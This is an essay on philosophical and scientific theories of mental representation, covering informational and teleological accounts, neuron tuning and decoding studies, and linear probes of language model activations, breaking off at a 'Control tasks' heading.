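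Suppose a child learns to hold out a hand whenever her dog state occurs, in a place where only dogs produce it. The state comes to control her hand because it indicates dogs. If a fox later triggers the state, she misrepresents the fox as a dog, because the state has failed to indicate a dog, which is the function it acquired through learning.

Although the state no longer has to exclude foxes, it had to do so during learning. Learning can recruit a state for indicating dogs only if the state has indicated dogs, so when and where recruitment happens, the state can't occur without a dog. Fodor doubts that this is often true of states that later misrepresent. Dretske could treat some sources of error as changes in the channel conditions, but he would have to specify those conditions without using mental notions such as attention.

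Stich also worries about how the requirement handles error. Monarch butterflies taste foul, and birds learn to avoid them. Viceroys are harmless but look like monarchs. If a bird learns where there are only monarchs, its inner state indicates monarchs, but if both are common there, the state indicates only "monarch or viceroy". Stich imagines a species of bird spread across a region where viceroys are common at one end and gradually thin out to none at the other. He sees no principled way to say where the birds' inner states begin to indicate monarchs, so when a bird in the middle avoids a rare viceroy, we can't say whether it has made a mistake.

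A strict reader of the 1981 definition could answer that even one viceroy in the relevant area prevents the state from indicating monarchs. But the size of that area is as unclear as it was for Henry's barns, since an animal's habitat may have no sharp edge.

### Features that come together

Even if the state is a perfect indicator during recruitment, it indicates too many things. In Stich's version of the experiment, a switch turns on the light and also closes a second switch, which connects the bar to the food supply. The rat's state therefore indicates that the light is on, that both switches are closed, that pressing the bar will produce food, and even that the laboratory has electricity. Stich is happy to exclude the electricity but doesn't know how to choose among the rest.

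Stich also gives a less artificial example. A dog's owner is kind when sober but beats the dog when drunk, and he fumbles with the lock when he comes home drunk. The dog learns to hide in the basement when it hears the fumbling. Stich finds that his intuitive notion of function doesn't settle whether the function of the dog's inner state is to indicate a sound, a drunk owner or an approaching beating.

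Correlations can't settle it either. If two features *F* and *G* always occur together in the cases that count, then

$$P(F \mid r) = P(G \mid r) \quad \text{and} \quad P(r \mid F) = P(r \mid G)$$

Every measure, strict or lenient, that uses only these probabilities and the features' own probabilities gives *F* and *G* the same score. So if the state is about only one feature, something other than these probabilities must make the difference. For the rat, we could ask what its state responds to, which is the light, or what made pressing the bar worthwhile, which was the connected food supply. Dretske's phrase "because it indicates" does not specify which question matters.

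Dretske had discussed a similar problem in 1986, while looking for what he called "nature's way of making a mistake". Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this sends them down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. Southern bacteria have their magnets reversed, so a southern bacterium moved to the North Atlantic swims up and dies. Its magnets have misrepresented its surroundings if their function is to indicate where there is less oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if their function is only to indicate the direction of the magnetic field.

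Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to keep learning new signs of the same thing. If it could learn to detect oxygen by temperature, light and any number of other signs, its state would not have the function of indicating any fixed list of signs. Barry Loewer objected that the list is finite because a creature stops learning when it dies. By 1988 Dretske no longer required this kind of learning for a state to have content, though he still required it for content that explains behavior.

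Cummins argues that the 1986 solution does not depend on functions. Dretske rejects the magnetic field as the content of a more complex creature's state because the state would not correlate with the field alone, even under ideal conditions, and one could give this reason without mentioning functions. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) examines the version in *Explaining Behavior* and concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation and function fails, though he thinks some aspects of the failure point to a better theory.

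### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted to account for error without appealing to history or normal conditions. His idea was that foxes trigger the walker's state only because dogs do. If dogs did not trigger it, there would be nothing to mistake a fox for, whereas if she learned to tell foxes apart, dogs would still trigger it. On his theory, a state means "dog" if

- it is a law that dogs cause the state, and
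- anything else that causes the state does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round.

The dependence has to hold at the present moment. Pavlov's dogs salivate at a bell only because they once salivated at food. As Fodor saw, if past dependence counted, their salivation would mean "food" in the way a thought does, and it doesn't.

The fox comes out as a mistake, but it is unclear whether the dependence really runs only one way. Cummins tests the idea with mice and shrews, and his argument applies equally to dogs and foxes. Both animals trigger the state by having a doglike look, so there are three places to break the connections:

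| What changes | Do dogs still trigger the state? | Do foxes still trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| The doglike look stops triggering the state | No | No |
| Foxes stop looking like dogs to her | Yes | No |
| Dogs lose the doglike look, perhaps through disease | No | Yes |

Fodor needs two claims to be true. The first is that if dogs didn't trigger the state, foxes wouldn't either, which is true in the first row but false in the third. The second is that if foxes didn't trigger the state, dogs still would, which is true in the second row but false in the first. So he has to use different rows for the two claims. Cummins admits that Fodor could write this into the definition, but doubts that the result would still explain *why* the state is about dogs.

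A microelectrode in the right place could also produce the state whether or not dogs did, so the second condition would rarely hold. And it is puzzling that foxes could cause a brain event only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that the state means "dog" and the walker mistakes foxes for dogs, but Fodor can't use this explanation, because he is trying to explain the meaning by the dependence.

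The theory also has trouble with the causes that link the animal to the state. Suppose dogs trigger the state only by producing a certain image on the retina. If that image no longer triggered the state, dogs wouldn't either. But if dogs changed their appearance, the image could still trigger it. By Fodor's rule, the state then seems to mean the image rather than dogs. In reality, many different images and sounds trigger the state, but then there may be no single law on which all the others depend.

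Robert Rupert's 1999 theory avoids these conditionals by counting actual encounters. In his theory, a state that represents a natural kind, such as a species, represents the kind that triggers it most efficiently, that is, in the largest share of encounters. If someone has met three dogs and six foxes, and all the dogs but only four of the foxes triggered a state, the state means "dog", even though foxes triggered it more often. The theory is similar to Usher's proposal and has its own odd results. A child who has seen few pigs may think of a pig more reliably when someone asks which animal goes "oink" than when she sees one, and her state might then represent the question.

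### The animals that use the signal

Ruth Millikan's theory, first published in 1984, focuses on whatever uses a state, which she calls its *consumer*. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. The splash means danger because diving helped beavers when there was danger. The splash need not be a reliable sign, because even if nine out of ten splashes were false alarms, the tenth might have saved enough lives to explain why beavers still dive.

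In general, we find a state's content by looking at the past occasions when using the state helped its consumer to survive or spread, and asking how the world had to be for that to happen. Vervet monkeys, for example, run into trees when they hear a leopard call, look up when they hear an eagle call and look down when they hear a snake call. Papineau says in *Teleosemantics* that each call is true when the response to it would be appropriate for the monkey's survival. This gives an eagle call a much narrower content than the long list of things whose probability it raises.

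But success usually depends on many conditions. When a bee dances, other bees fly off in a direction that corresponds to the dance, and they get food only if there are flowers there. They also need light, calm weather and a route without predators. Why does the dance mean "flowers that way" and not "no predators that way"? Cummins interprets Millikan as treating flowers as a basic factor and the rest as background. He compares the formula for the period of a simple pendulum:

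$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{l/g}$$

We can start describing a pendulum with its length *l* and gravity *g* and correct for air resistance later, but we can't start with air resistance and add length later, because a pendulum without length would not be a pendulum. Likewise, a bee could find food if there were no predators, but not if there were no flowers.

Suppose rabbits evolve a brain state that makes them freeze when they see a dog. On this theory, if only dogs hunted their ancestors, a rabbit that freezes at a fox has made a mistake. If foxes hunted them too, freezing at foxes also saved lives, and the content may be closer to "predator", as Nicholas Agar suggests for such cases. The content then includes foxes because they were dangerous, not merely because they triggered the state.

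### What the frog's detector represents

A frog shoots out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. In its natural surroundings such things are usually flies or other insects that it can eat. The state in its visual system that triggers the snap might therefore represent a fly, food, or something small, dark and moving. These contents give different verdicts on whether the frog has made a mistake:

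| What the frog snaps at | "Fly" | "Frog food" | "Small, dark and moving" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Another edible insect | Mistake | Correct | Correct |
| A dark pellet that someone flicks past | Mistake | Mistake | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand, after brain damage | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |

Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, calls this "the edifying fable of the frogs and the flies." He objects that if all the small, dark, moving things in the pond were flies, snapping at small, dark, moving things would be exactly as useful as snapping at flies. Evolution would then give us no reason to choose between the two contents.

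Defenders of functional theories reply that a trait can have two effects that always occur together, although only one explains why the trait spread. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive. This answer works for hearts and shows that functions can separate features that correlations can't, but it doesn't settle the case of the frog. The frog got food by responding to small, dark, moving things, so both the look of the fly and its food value help explain why the detector spread.

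Millikan argues that the frog's state represents frog food. The state's consumer is the system that catches prey, and its snaps helped frogs only when they landed on food, not on a small, dark, moving pellet. She also thinks a state can represent a property that doesn't cause it. Nobody can see that something is nutritious, but she doesn't want to conclude from this that a tortoise can't think there is food in a certain direction.

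Karen Neander argues that the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving. On her theory, a visual state represents what the visual system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. Evolution can favor a sensitivity only if some ancestor had it, and no frog's visual system was ever sensitive to food value as such. The detector was useful because small, dark, moving things were often nutritious, but their food value is not part of the content.

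Her theory also has to explain why the state represents the object rather than the light that reaches the eye, since the system responds to both. She answers that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

Neander thinks her answer fits the science of vision better, because mainstream theories hold that the visual system represents visible surface features before anything hidden. (Philosophie.ch's *Karen Neander* lists her as an author of the encyclopedia entry that sets out this comparison, so the entry's sympathy for her theory is not independent support.) The frog can still be wrong on such a view, although some early writers assumed it could not. As the last row of the table shows, frogs with damage to part of the brain will try to catch a hand or even their own legs.

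Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu makes Millikan's answer look less attractive. These imaginary creatures are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They like the experience, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red, which keeps them away from predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it protects them in this way. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf in that direction, and she accepts this. But a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's view by arguing that a wish to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing the hill, but a wish to see something red seems a good enough reason.

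Neander's answer seems better as an account of what the frog's detector represents. When a healthy frog snaps at a pellet, its eyes have detected what they are able to detect, and the failure is that the frog hasn't been fed. But her answer would be harder to extend to a thought about tomorrow, since tomorrow doesn't cause that thought. She offers the theory only for perception.

Other philosophers combine the two answers or refuse to choose. Agar proposes "small, dark, moving food" as the content. Withrington keeps Millikan's emphasis on benefits for signals between animals, but adds that what a signal represents must also help cause the sender to produce it. Papineau thinks the content may be indeterminate in animals that don't have separate beliefs and desires. Egan goes further in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, saying that no existing informational or functional theory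 gives mental states the fine-grained, determinate content that people assume they have.

### What is left of necessity

None of these theories requires a dog to be present whenever the "dog" state occurs. If one did, the walker could not be wrong. Stampe's theory requires the dog's presence only under normal conditions, and Dretske's requires it only during the period of learning or recruitment. So on Dretske's 1988 theory, necessity is a condition on how the state got its content, not on its later use.

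Millikan and Neander drop the requirement even for the past. Ancestral frogs may have snapped at plenty of things that weren't food, and their detectors may sometimes have fired when nothing small and dark was moving. For Millikan, food was necessary for the snap to feed the frog, but not for the state to occur. For Neander, it is enough that the detector tended to respond to small, dark, moving things and spread because of that tendency. Fodor's theory doesn't require necessity either, since it allows foxes to trigger a state that represents dogs, as long as they do so only because dogs do.

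Requiring a state to have been right at some point can also be a disadvantage for a theory. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that some experiences may always be wrong in the same way. Perhaps nothing has the colors that our experiences represent. If so, no color experience has ever indicated a color, and learning could not have recruited one because it did. Mendelovici claims only that a theory of representation shouldn't rule this case out in advance, not that there are no colors. That seems fair, though a defender of Dretske could answer that color experiences represent whatever surface property they track.

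### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produces an exact physical duplicate of him. In the version in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, the duplicate, Swampman, forms in the Florida Everglades after a lightning strike. Swampman walks and talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything.

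If functions come from evolution or learning, nothing in Swampman has a function. On the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Neander, his brain states therefore have no content that could be true or false, so he has no beliefs about philosophy and doesn't see the alligator in front of him as an alligator. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which this consequence was the main thing that kept its author's like-minded colleagues from accepting such theories.

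Fodor's theory ignores history, so it can allow that Swampman has thoughts, which is the more intuitive verdict. The necessary-condition account of natural information doesn't mention history either. If Swampman's eyes and nerves work like Davidson's, and if in the circumstances only an alligator would put him in a certain state, that state carries the information that there is an alligator. So someone who accepts Dretske's whole theory should say that Swampman has plenty of information but, at first, no representations.

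Even people who think Swampman has thoughts have to admit that some of his thoughts differ from Davidson's. Swampman can't remember Davidson's childhood, since he wasn't there, and if he thinks he is going home to his wife, he is wrong. Twin Earth cases suggest that thoughts about water depend on more than the thinker's brain, so it isn't obvious that a duplicate must share the original's thoughts.

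Dretske replied with an example in which a storm in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his old car, a Toyota Tercel. The duplicate's "fuel gauge" doesn't move when the amount of fuel changes. Dretske says we have no basis for calling the gauge broken, even if it seems to be, because nothing designed it to do anything. He thinks that if we can give up the intuition that it is broken, perhaps we can give up the one about Swampman too. This is persuasive for gauges but less so for minds, because it also seems that Swampman would be conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he sees something red, and this sounds like a representation. Dretske is prepared to deny that Swampman is conscious.

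Millikan and Neander have also argued that intuitions about Swampman are irrelevant. People who knew no chemistry would have called XYZ water, and they would have been wrong, because water is H₂O. Similarly, representation might turn out to depend on history, even though Swampman seems to represent things. Biologists already classify some things by their history, such as species and offspring, and they still count a failed kidney as a kidney. But this reply works only if a historical theory is the best account of creatures that actually exist, and supporters of historical theories have not yet agreed on one, as their dispute about the frog shows.

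Theories differ on when Swampman would have his first representation. On Dretske's 1988 account, he could get one by learning. If he burned his hand on a stove, and a state then came to make him pull his hand away because that state indicated the stove, it would represent the stove from then on. If the senses get their functions only from natural selection, learning would not give his visual system the function of responding to anything.

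## Deciding what a brain state represents

Theories that tie content to evolution or learning give an experimenter little to measure, because an electrode can't record how a cell got its function. She can instead show an animal or a patient a series of stimuli and count the cell's spikes, the brief electrical pulses it fires. If the cell fires much more for one kind of stimulus than for others, researchers call it *tuned* to that kind, and they often also say that it signals or represents it.

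### From tuning to content

A tuning experiment presents a feature and measures the firing, so it estimates P(*r* | *F*). The claim that the firing signals the feature depends on P(*F* | *r*), because the rest of the brain receives the firing but not the experimenter's list of stimuli.

As with the hawk detector, the probability that the feature is present when the cell fires depends on how common the feature is. Suppose a cell fires at every picture of a certain actress and at 1% of other pictures. If seven of an experimenter's 87 pictures show the actress, about 90% of the cell's responses will be to her. If she is one in a thousand of the faces the patient sees outside the laboratory, only about 9% of the responses will be to her.

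Her rarity would not matter if nothing else could trigger the cell, but the experimenter would have to try everything else to establish that. If the cell responds to 1% of other pictures, there is still a 45% chance (.99⁸⁰) that none of the 80 others in the set will trigger it.

A limited set of stimuli can also fail to separate features that occur together. The review *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cells early in the visual system that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. One could say that such a cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, or a bit of texture. An experimenter who shows the cell only bright bars on a dark screen can't tell which of these it represents.

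### Cells that respond to one person

One famous cell responded to seven of 87 pictures. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) described it in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They recorded from cells in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory, in eight patients with epilepsy. Doctors had implanted electrodes in these patients to find out where their seizures began. In a first session, a patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. Soon afterwards, the patient saw a set of about 89 pictures, with three to eight different views of each person or thing that had triggered a cell. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time.

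Of the 993 units recorded (single cells, or small groups whose signals the electrode couldn't separate), 132 responded to at least one picture. Of these, 51 responded to different views of the same person, building, animal or object.

In one patient, a cell fired at all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, averaging nearly five spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared. None of the other 80 pictures produced a significant response. In another patient, a cell fired at photographs and a drawing of Halle Berry, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the written words "Halle Berry". Her appearance can't explain all of these responses, since her written name looks nothing like her face.

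The results depend partly on how the researchers described the feature. The pictures that did not trigger the first cell included some of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. If the feature is Aniston's presence in the picture, these were misses, which the necessary-condition account allows. Quian Quiroga and colleagues instead grouped these pictures with the "other images", so a response to one of them would have counted as a false positive.

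The researchers did not claim that the cell responds only to Jennifer Aniston. They had explored "a tiny portion of stimulus space", and they took their success as a reason for caution, because if a cell responded to just one of the thousands of people and things a patient knows, they would have been lucky to find that one among fewer than a hundred pictures. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object.

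According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston cell also responded to a picture that showed Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*, but not Aniston. Nautilus' *Finding the Concept That Is Jennifer Aniston in My Brain* describes the cell as responding to Aniston's character, Rachel. But Kudrow played a different character, so if we want one feature that covers both responses, the series seems a better choice.

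Kudrow is a different kind of twin from Trudy, because she doesn't look much like Aniston but people associate the two actresses. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, found that when a cell responded to more than one person or place, these were usually related, according to the patients' own ratings and a measure based on the web. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* estimates that a cell that responds to one person has about a 4% chance of also responding to a closely associated person, and under a 1% chance of responding to an unrelated one. When a cell does respond to two people, its responses to them have similar strength and timing, so its firing alone doesn't show which of them the patient is seeing.

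These small percentages add up. Suppose a patient can recognize 1,000 other people, of whom 20 are closely associated with Aniston, and each of the rest has a half-percent chance of triggering the cell. On average, about six people besides Aniston would trigger it. By the strict standard, its firing carries only the information that one of these seven people is present. That still rules out more than 99% of the people the patient knows.

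Another unit in the 2005 study fired at pictures of the Sydney Opera House, at the words "Sydney Opera", and at pictures of a Baha'i temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the researchers counted the two buildings as one. The firing may have very reliably indicated what the patient thought was on the screen, even though it did not carry the information that the opera house was there. Whether the response to the temple was a false positive therefore depends on whether we are asking which building was shown or which building the patient thought was shown.

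### Receptors in the skin

With enough time, researchers might find every person who triggers a cell, but even a complete list of triggers for the receptors that respond to heat and cold would not pick out one temperature. In *Of sensory systems and the "aboutness" of mental states*, Akins (1996) used the physiology of these receptors to argue against what she calls the traditional view, that the senses detect objective features of the outside world.

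The skin has separate receptors for warmth and cold. Their firing depends on the current temperature and how fast it is changing, and some parts of the body have far more receptors than others. The skin's starting temperature matters too. If you put one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then move both to tepid water, the tepid water feels colder to the hand that was in warm water.

On the traditional view, this looks like a bad thermometer, in two ways. One is that the same temperature produces different responses, as it does in the two hands. The necessary-condition account allows this, as it does for mercury and electric thermometers. The other is more serious. The same response can occur at different temperatures, because a receptor's steady firing is highest at some middle temperature and falls off on both sides of it. A change in temperature can also raise or lower the firing.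 A cold receptor might, for example, behave like this (the figures are invented):

| Temperature of the skin | Change | Firing |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C | None | 6 spikes a second |
| 33°C | None | 6 spikes a second |
| 36°C | Falling fast | 6 spikes a second |

None of the three temperatures is necessary for this rate of firing. The necessary condition is that the skin has one of a range of combinations of temperature and temperature change, and English has no word for that range.

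A defender of the traditional view could treat the starting temperature and the part of the body as channel conditions. If a hand always started at 33°C, a given response might well correspond to one temperature. But skin temperature varies all day, unlike the spring in a fuel gauge, so holding the starting temperature fixed is hard to justify. Looking at several receptors together is more promising. The cold receptor fires at the same rate at a steady 20°C and a steady 33°C, but the warm receptors nearby probably don't. Their combined firing could then carry information about temperature that no single receptor carries.

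Akins calls such systems *narcissistic*. Their signals concern what matters to the animal about the condition of its receptors and the skin around them. An animal whose foot is cooling fast needs to move it, whatever the exact temperature of the snow. Akins suggests that the signals of many sensory systems may not be *about* anything in the familiar sense.

This last step does not seem to follow. The condition of a patch of skin is objective, even if it takes a long description to specify, and a receptor can indicate it. The argument works better against the assumption that a cell must signal whatever quantity the experimenter chose to vary.

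### Spikes, bursts and patterns

Before we can ask what is necessary for a state, we need to know which occurrences count as the same state. Zalabardo (1995), in *A Problem for Information Theoretic Semantics*, points out that a neural event has many properties, and that theories such as Fodor's need to specify which of them matter for its content. He imagines a woman who makes judgments by dropping written words into a box in her head, "horse" when she sees a horse and "hornet" when she sees a hornet. Only horses produce the state if it is an inscription of "horse", but hornets also produce it if it is any inscription that begins with "hor".

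The same problem arises for real cells, which researchers can describe by single spikes, by the rate of firing, or by a pattern of activity across many cells. For the Aniston cell, each description gives a different result:

| What counts as the state | When it occurs | What it shows about who is in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| One spike | Every half-minute or so, whatever the patient sees | Very little |
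| A burst of about five spikes | When the patient sees Aniston or Kudrow, and perhaps others | That it is one of these people |
| A pattern across many cells | Perhaps only when the patient sees Aniston | Perhaps that it is Aniston |

The cell's background rate was .02 spikes per 700 milliseconds, or about 100 spikes an hour. If the patient saw one picture of Aniston an hour and the cell answered with five spikes, fewer than 5% of its spikes would be responses to her picture. But a burst of five spikes in a third of a second would rarely happen by chance. There is some evidence for the last row, though it is less certain. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* estimates that the groups of cells that respond to two pictures of one person overlap by about 80%, while those for two associated people overlap by about 4%.

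The exact activity of a whole brain probably never occurs twice. If we described a state in that much detail and counted frequencies, whatever was present on the one occasion when the state occurred would have a probability of 1 given that state. To learn anything from an experiment, researchers have to treat similar patterns as the same state, and which patterns they group together affects what the state seems to indicate.

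Zalabardo also describes a case in which the most specific description of what a state indicates gives the wrong content. Mary uses the word "red" exactly as everyone else does, but dark red things and light red things have completely different effects on her brain: one neural state occurs only with dark red and another only with light red. Each state carries the information that something is red, since anything dark red or light red is red. But if each state represented the most specific color it indicates, Mary could judge that a thing was dark red or that it was light red, never simply that it was red.

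To avoid this, we could count the two neural states as one because they play the same role in Mary's thinking. But their roles may not match exactly. She might say "red" more loudly when the thing is dark. Producing the same word isn't enough either, since thoughts about a river bank and a savings bank both make people say "bank". Zalabardo worries that we can pick out the similarities that matter only if we already know that both states mean *red*. In that case, we would be assuming the content that the theory was meant to explain. He calls this the *preemption problem*, and he claims only that it may be serious.

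Neuroscientists can partly settle which state to choose by finding out what the next cells in the pathway respond to. If those cells add up spikes over a tenth of a second, the firing rate is a sensible choice. If they respond only when particular cells fire together, the pattern of firing is a better one. Researchers can discover this without knowing what the activity means. But the choice of state then depends on how the brain uses the activity, as well as on what the activity correlates with.

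### Churchland's maps

The philosopher Paul Churchland thinks it is a mistake to look for the content of brain states one at a time. According to a review of his book *Plato's Camera* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he sees the brain as a set of maps that it builds up slowly through learning. The firing rates of a group of cells are the coordinates of a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are cells. In the space for faces, a familiar face produces activity in one region, and the content of that activity depends on where the region lies in relation to the others.

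For a simple example, take two people who each use two cells to distinguish Ann, Ben and Carla:

| | First person's cells | Second person's cells |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | (0, 0) | (10, 10) |
| **Ben** | (3, 0) | (10, 13) |
| **Carla** | (0, 4) | (14, 10) |

No face produces the same pair of firing rates in both people. But in each person, the point for Ann is 3 units from the point for Ben and 4 from the point for Carla, and the points for Ben and Carla are 5 apart. On Churchland's view, the two maps match because these distances are the same in both. *Neurosemantics* (Churchland, 2009) begins with the problem of how to match one person's concepts with another's, and this view suggests an answer.

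Churchland makes two objections to indicator semantics. The first is that no law of nature connects, say, socks with a particular brain state. The reviewers reply that this takes Fodor too literally, since he needs only a reliable causal connection of the right sort. The second is that there can be "No representation without at least some comprehension", so a state that belongs to no larger system would represent nothing. The reviewers think this is a fair contrast with Fodor, who assigns content to symbols one by one. But they add that many philosophers think a state's content depends on how it is used as well as on what it indicates, and could readily accept Churchland's maps.

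The maps may also depend on indication. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Eric Thomson says that Churchland's theory is already informational, and that the information is about distances between things rather than about individual things. Distances alone don't determine what a map represents. A map of three towns 3, 4 and 5 miles apart would have the same shape as the map of Ann, Ben and Carla. A richer map would fit fewer things by accident, but Judy and Trudy would still share a point in Sam's map of faces, and Smith and twin-Smith would still have the same map of liquids. To say which domain a map represents, we apparently need some connection between its points and the things in that domain.

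The theory makes mistakes easier to understand. When the walker sees a fox at dusk, her brain activity may fall in the region for dogs. If the region gets its content from its place in the whole map, it can represent dogs even though a fox has just activated it, and even if there was never a time when only dogs activated it.

### What a decoder can find

Neuroscientists compare maps in a similar way. In *representational similarity analysis*, they take two brains, or a brain and a computer model, and measure in each how much the activity patterns for each pair of stimuli differ. They then check whether the same pairs produce very different patterns in both.

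In a *decoding* study, they try to work out the stimulus from the activity. They record many patterns, label each one with the stimulus that produced it, and let a computer look for a rule that predicts the labels. Then they test the rule on patterns that the computer has not seen. The rule is usually linear, which means that it multiplies each cell's firing rate $r_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and reports the feature if the total is above a threshold $\theta$:

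$$\sum_i w_i r_i > \theta$$

(Researchers study artificial neural networks in much the same way, with probes.)

Decoding infers the feature from the state, which is the direction required for a claim about P(*F* | *r*). If it succeeds, the activity differed systematically between stimuli with the feature and stimuli without it. But the result applies only to the stimuli in the experiment. A decoder that separates faces from houses might rely on the roundness of the faces, and might then output "face" when the patient sees a clock.

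Failure to decode a feature from brain activity doesn't show that the activity carries no information about it. Suppose a face is present exactly when only one of two cells is firing. The activity then settles whether there is a face, so it carries that information on the necessary-condition account. But no linear rule can classify all four combinations of firing and silence correctly. The measurements may also be too crude. Baker and colleagues note that brain scans can miss information that is confined to a few cells or lasts only a moment.

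They also point out that the output of the retina contains information about which object a person is looking at, though a linear rule can find that information only after a great deal of further processing. The later stages can put the information into a form that is easier to use, but they can't add information about the object that was not in the retina's output.

Even a perfect decoder doesn't show that the brain uses what the decoder finds. The decoder, its labels and the computer that chose its weights are all outside the brain. Scientists can use the oxygen level of the blood in part of the brain to tell how active the cells there are, without assuming that the brain does the same. Baker and colleagues report that experiments have found decodable information in the brain that has no effect on behavior.

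To find out whether the brain uses some activity, researchers have to change that activity. In one task, a monkey watches a field of moving dots and judges which way they are moving overall. Cells in several brain areas may carry information about the direction. When researchers interfered with area MT, they changed the monkey's judgments, which is much better evidence that the monkey relies on MT than decoding alone could provide.

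### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues sort concepts of representation into three levels. They think that people who disagree about what the brain represents are often using different concepts.

- **Level 1:** an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. This requires only that the state depend statistically on the feature, so it is much weaker than Dretske's condition and closer to Scarantino's. Heart rate represents excitement at this level.
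- **Level 2:** the information must also be useful for the animal's goals, or be in a form that some later process could use.
- **Level 3:** the state must actually affect what happens later, either in behavior or in other parts of the system.

Different methods provide evidence for different levels:

| Method | Level it reaches | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a cell's tuning | 1 | Whether anything could use the information |
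| Linear decoding | 2 | Whether anything does use it |
| Representational similarity analysis | 2 | Whether anything does use it |
| Stimulating or damaging an area | 3 | Often, exactly what the activity represents |

The 2005 study of the Aniston cell is mainly at Level 1, but it also includes the Level 2 claim that a few such cells would be enough to decode who was in a picture.

Baker and colleagues argue that higher levels are not better, because each level suits different research. But researchers may not always have evidence for the concept they have in mind. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some visitors to Baker and colleagues' poster said they thought about representation at a higher level than they published at, and none said the reverse.

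The answer to the disjunction problem also depends on the level. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. Suppose that outlets and faces produced the same activity in the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces (a real study did find some differences). At Level 1, the activity represents "face or outlet" and is correct in both cases. At Level 2, a researcher can say that people need to recognize other people far more than outlets, so the activity represents a face and is wrong when an outlet causes it.

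That answer, though it seems sensible, comes from the researcher's assumption about what people need. Someone who thinks the region's task is to detect anything with two eyes and a mouth would say it worked correctly. Baker and colleagues accept that Level 2 gives no way to settle such disagreements.

Level 3 adds evidence about what the region does. Stimulating the fusiform face area makes people see something like a face, and damage to it can impair their recognition of faces while leaving other visual abilities intact. This selective loss supports "face" over "face or outlet". But knowing a state's effects doesn't always settle its content, as the dispute about the frog's detector illustrates. Changing the stimulus can narrow the options. If a frog hunts a piece of cardboard with only a worm's general shape and movement, it is presumably relying on features that the cardboard and the worm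 share.

In principle, researchers could take the Aniston cell to Level 3 by stimulating it and asking the patient who came to mind. If the patient thought of Aniston and never of Kudrow, that would be some evidence that the brain uses the cell's firing to represent Aniston, even though Kudrow can trigger it. But stimulation usually affects many cells at once, so it would be hard to tell how much this cell contributed to the patient's answer.

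## Deciding what an internal state of a machine represents

Unlike an experimenter who stimulates a brain, a researcher studying an artificial neural network can change a single activation and leave the others alone. She can also record every activation and rerun the network on the same input as often as she likes. Much of this work concerns language models, which predict the next word (or piece of a word) in a text. Each layer of the model turns a sentence into long lists of numbers, and researchers want to know what the patterns in those numbers represent.

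### Training a probe

Suppose she wants to know whether a model's activations indicate that a statement is true. She collects statements, labels each one true or false, runs them through the model and records the activations *h* from one layer. A linear probe, like a neuroscientist's linear decoder, uses a weighted sum of these numbers. It turns the sum into a probability that the label is "true":

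$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

She trains the probe by adjusting the weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit the labels, without changing the model, and then tests it on new statements. If we say the probe "fires" whenever *p* is above 1/2, then the state *r* is any pattern of activations that makes it fire, and the feature *F* is the statement's being true.

The probe's accuracy is the share of test statements on which its output matches the label, so false positives and misses lower it equally. On 500 true and 500 false statements, a probe with 100 false positives and no misses scores 90%, and so does a probe with 100 misses and no false positives. Only the second probe meets the necessary-condition account's standard on those statements, because it never fires on a false one.

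If Canada moved its capital tomorrow, "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" would become false, but a model would produce the same activations for it unless someone retrained the model. While the model stays fixed, its activations depend on the sentence it receives, not on where the capital is. The relevant alternatives in such an experiment are therefore other sentences, and a claim that the activations indicate truth must be about some range of sentences.

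Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains what a successful probe establishes in terms of *mutual information*, the average number of bits that the activations supply about a label *Z*:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \geq H(Z) - L$$

*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations, and *L* is the probe's average error, both measured in bits. If half the statements are true, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, so if the probe's average error is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about whether a statement is true. A better probe might find more. Because mutual information is an average, it can be high even if the probe has many false positives.

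### Control tasks

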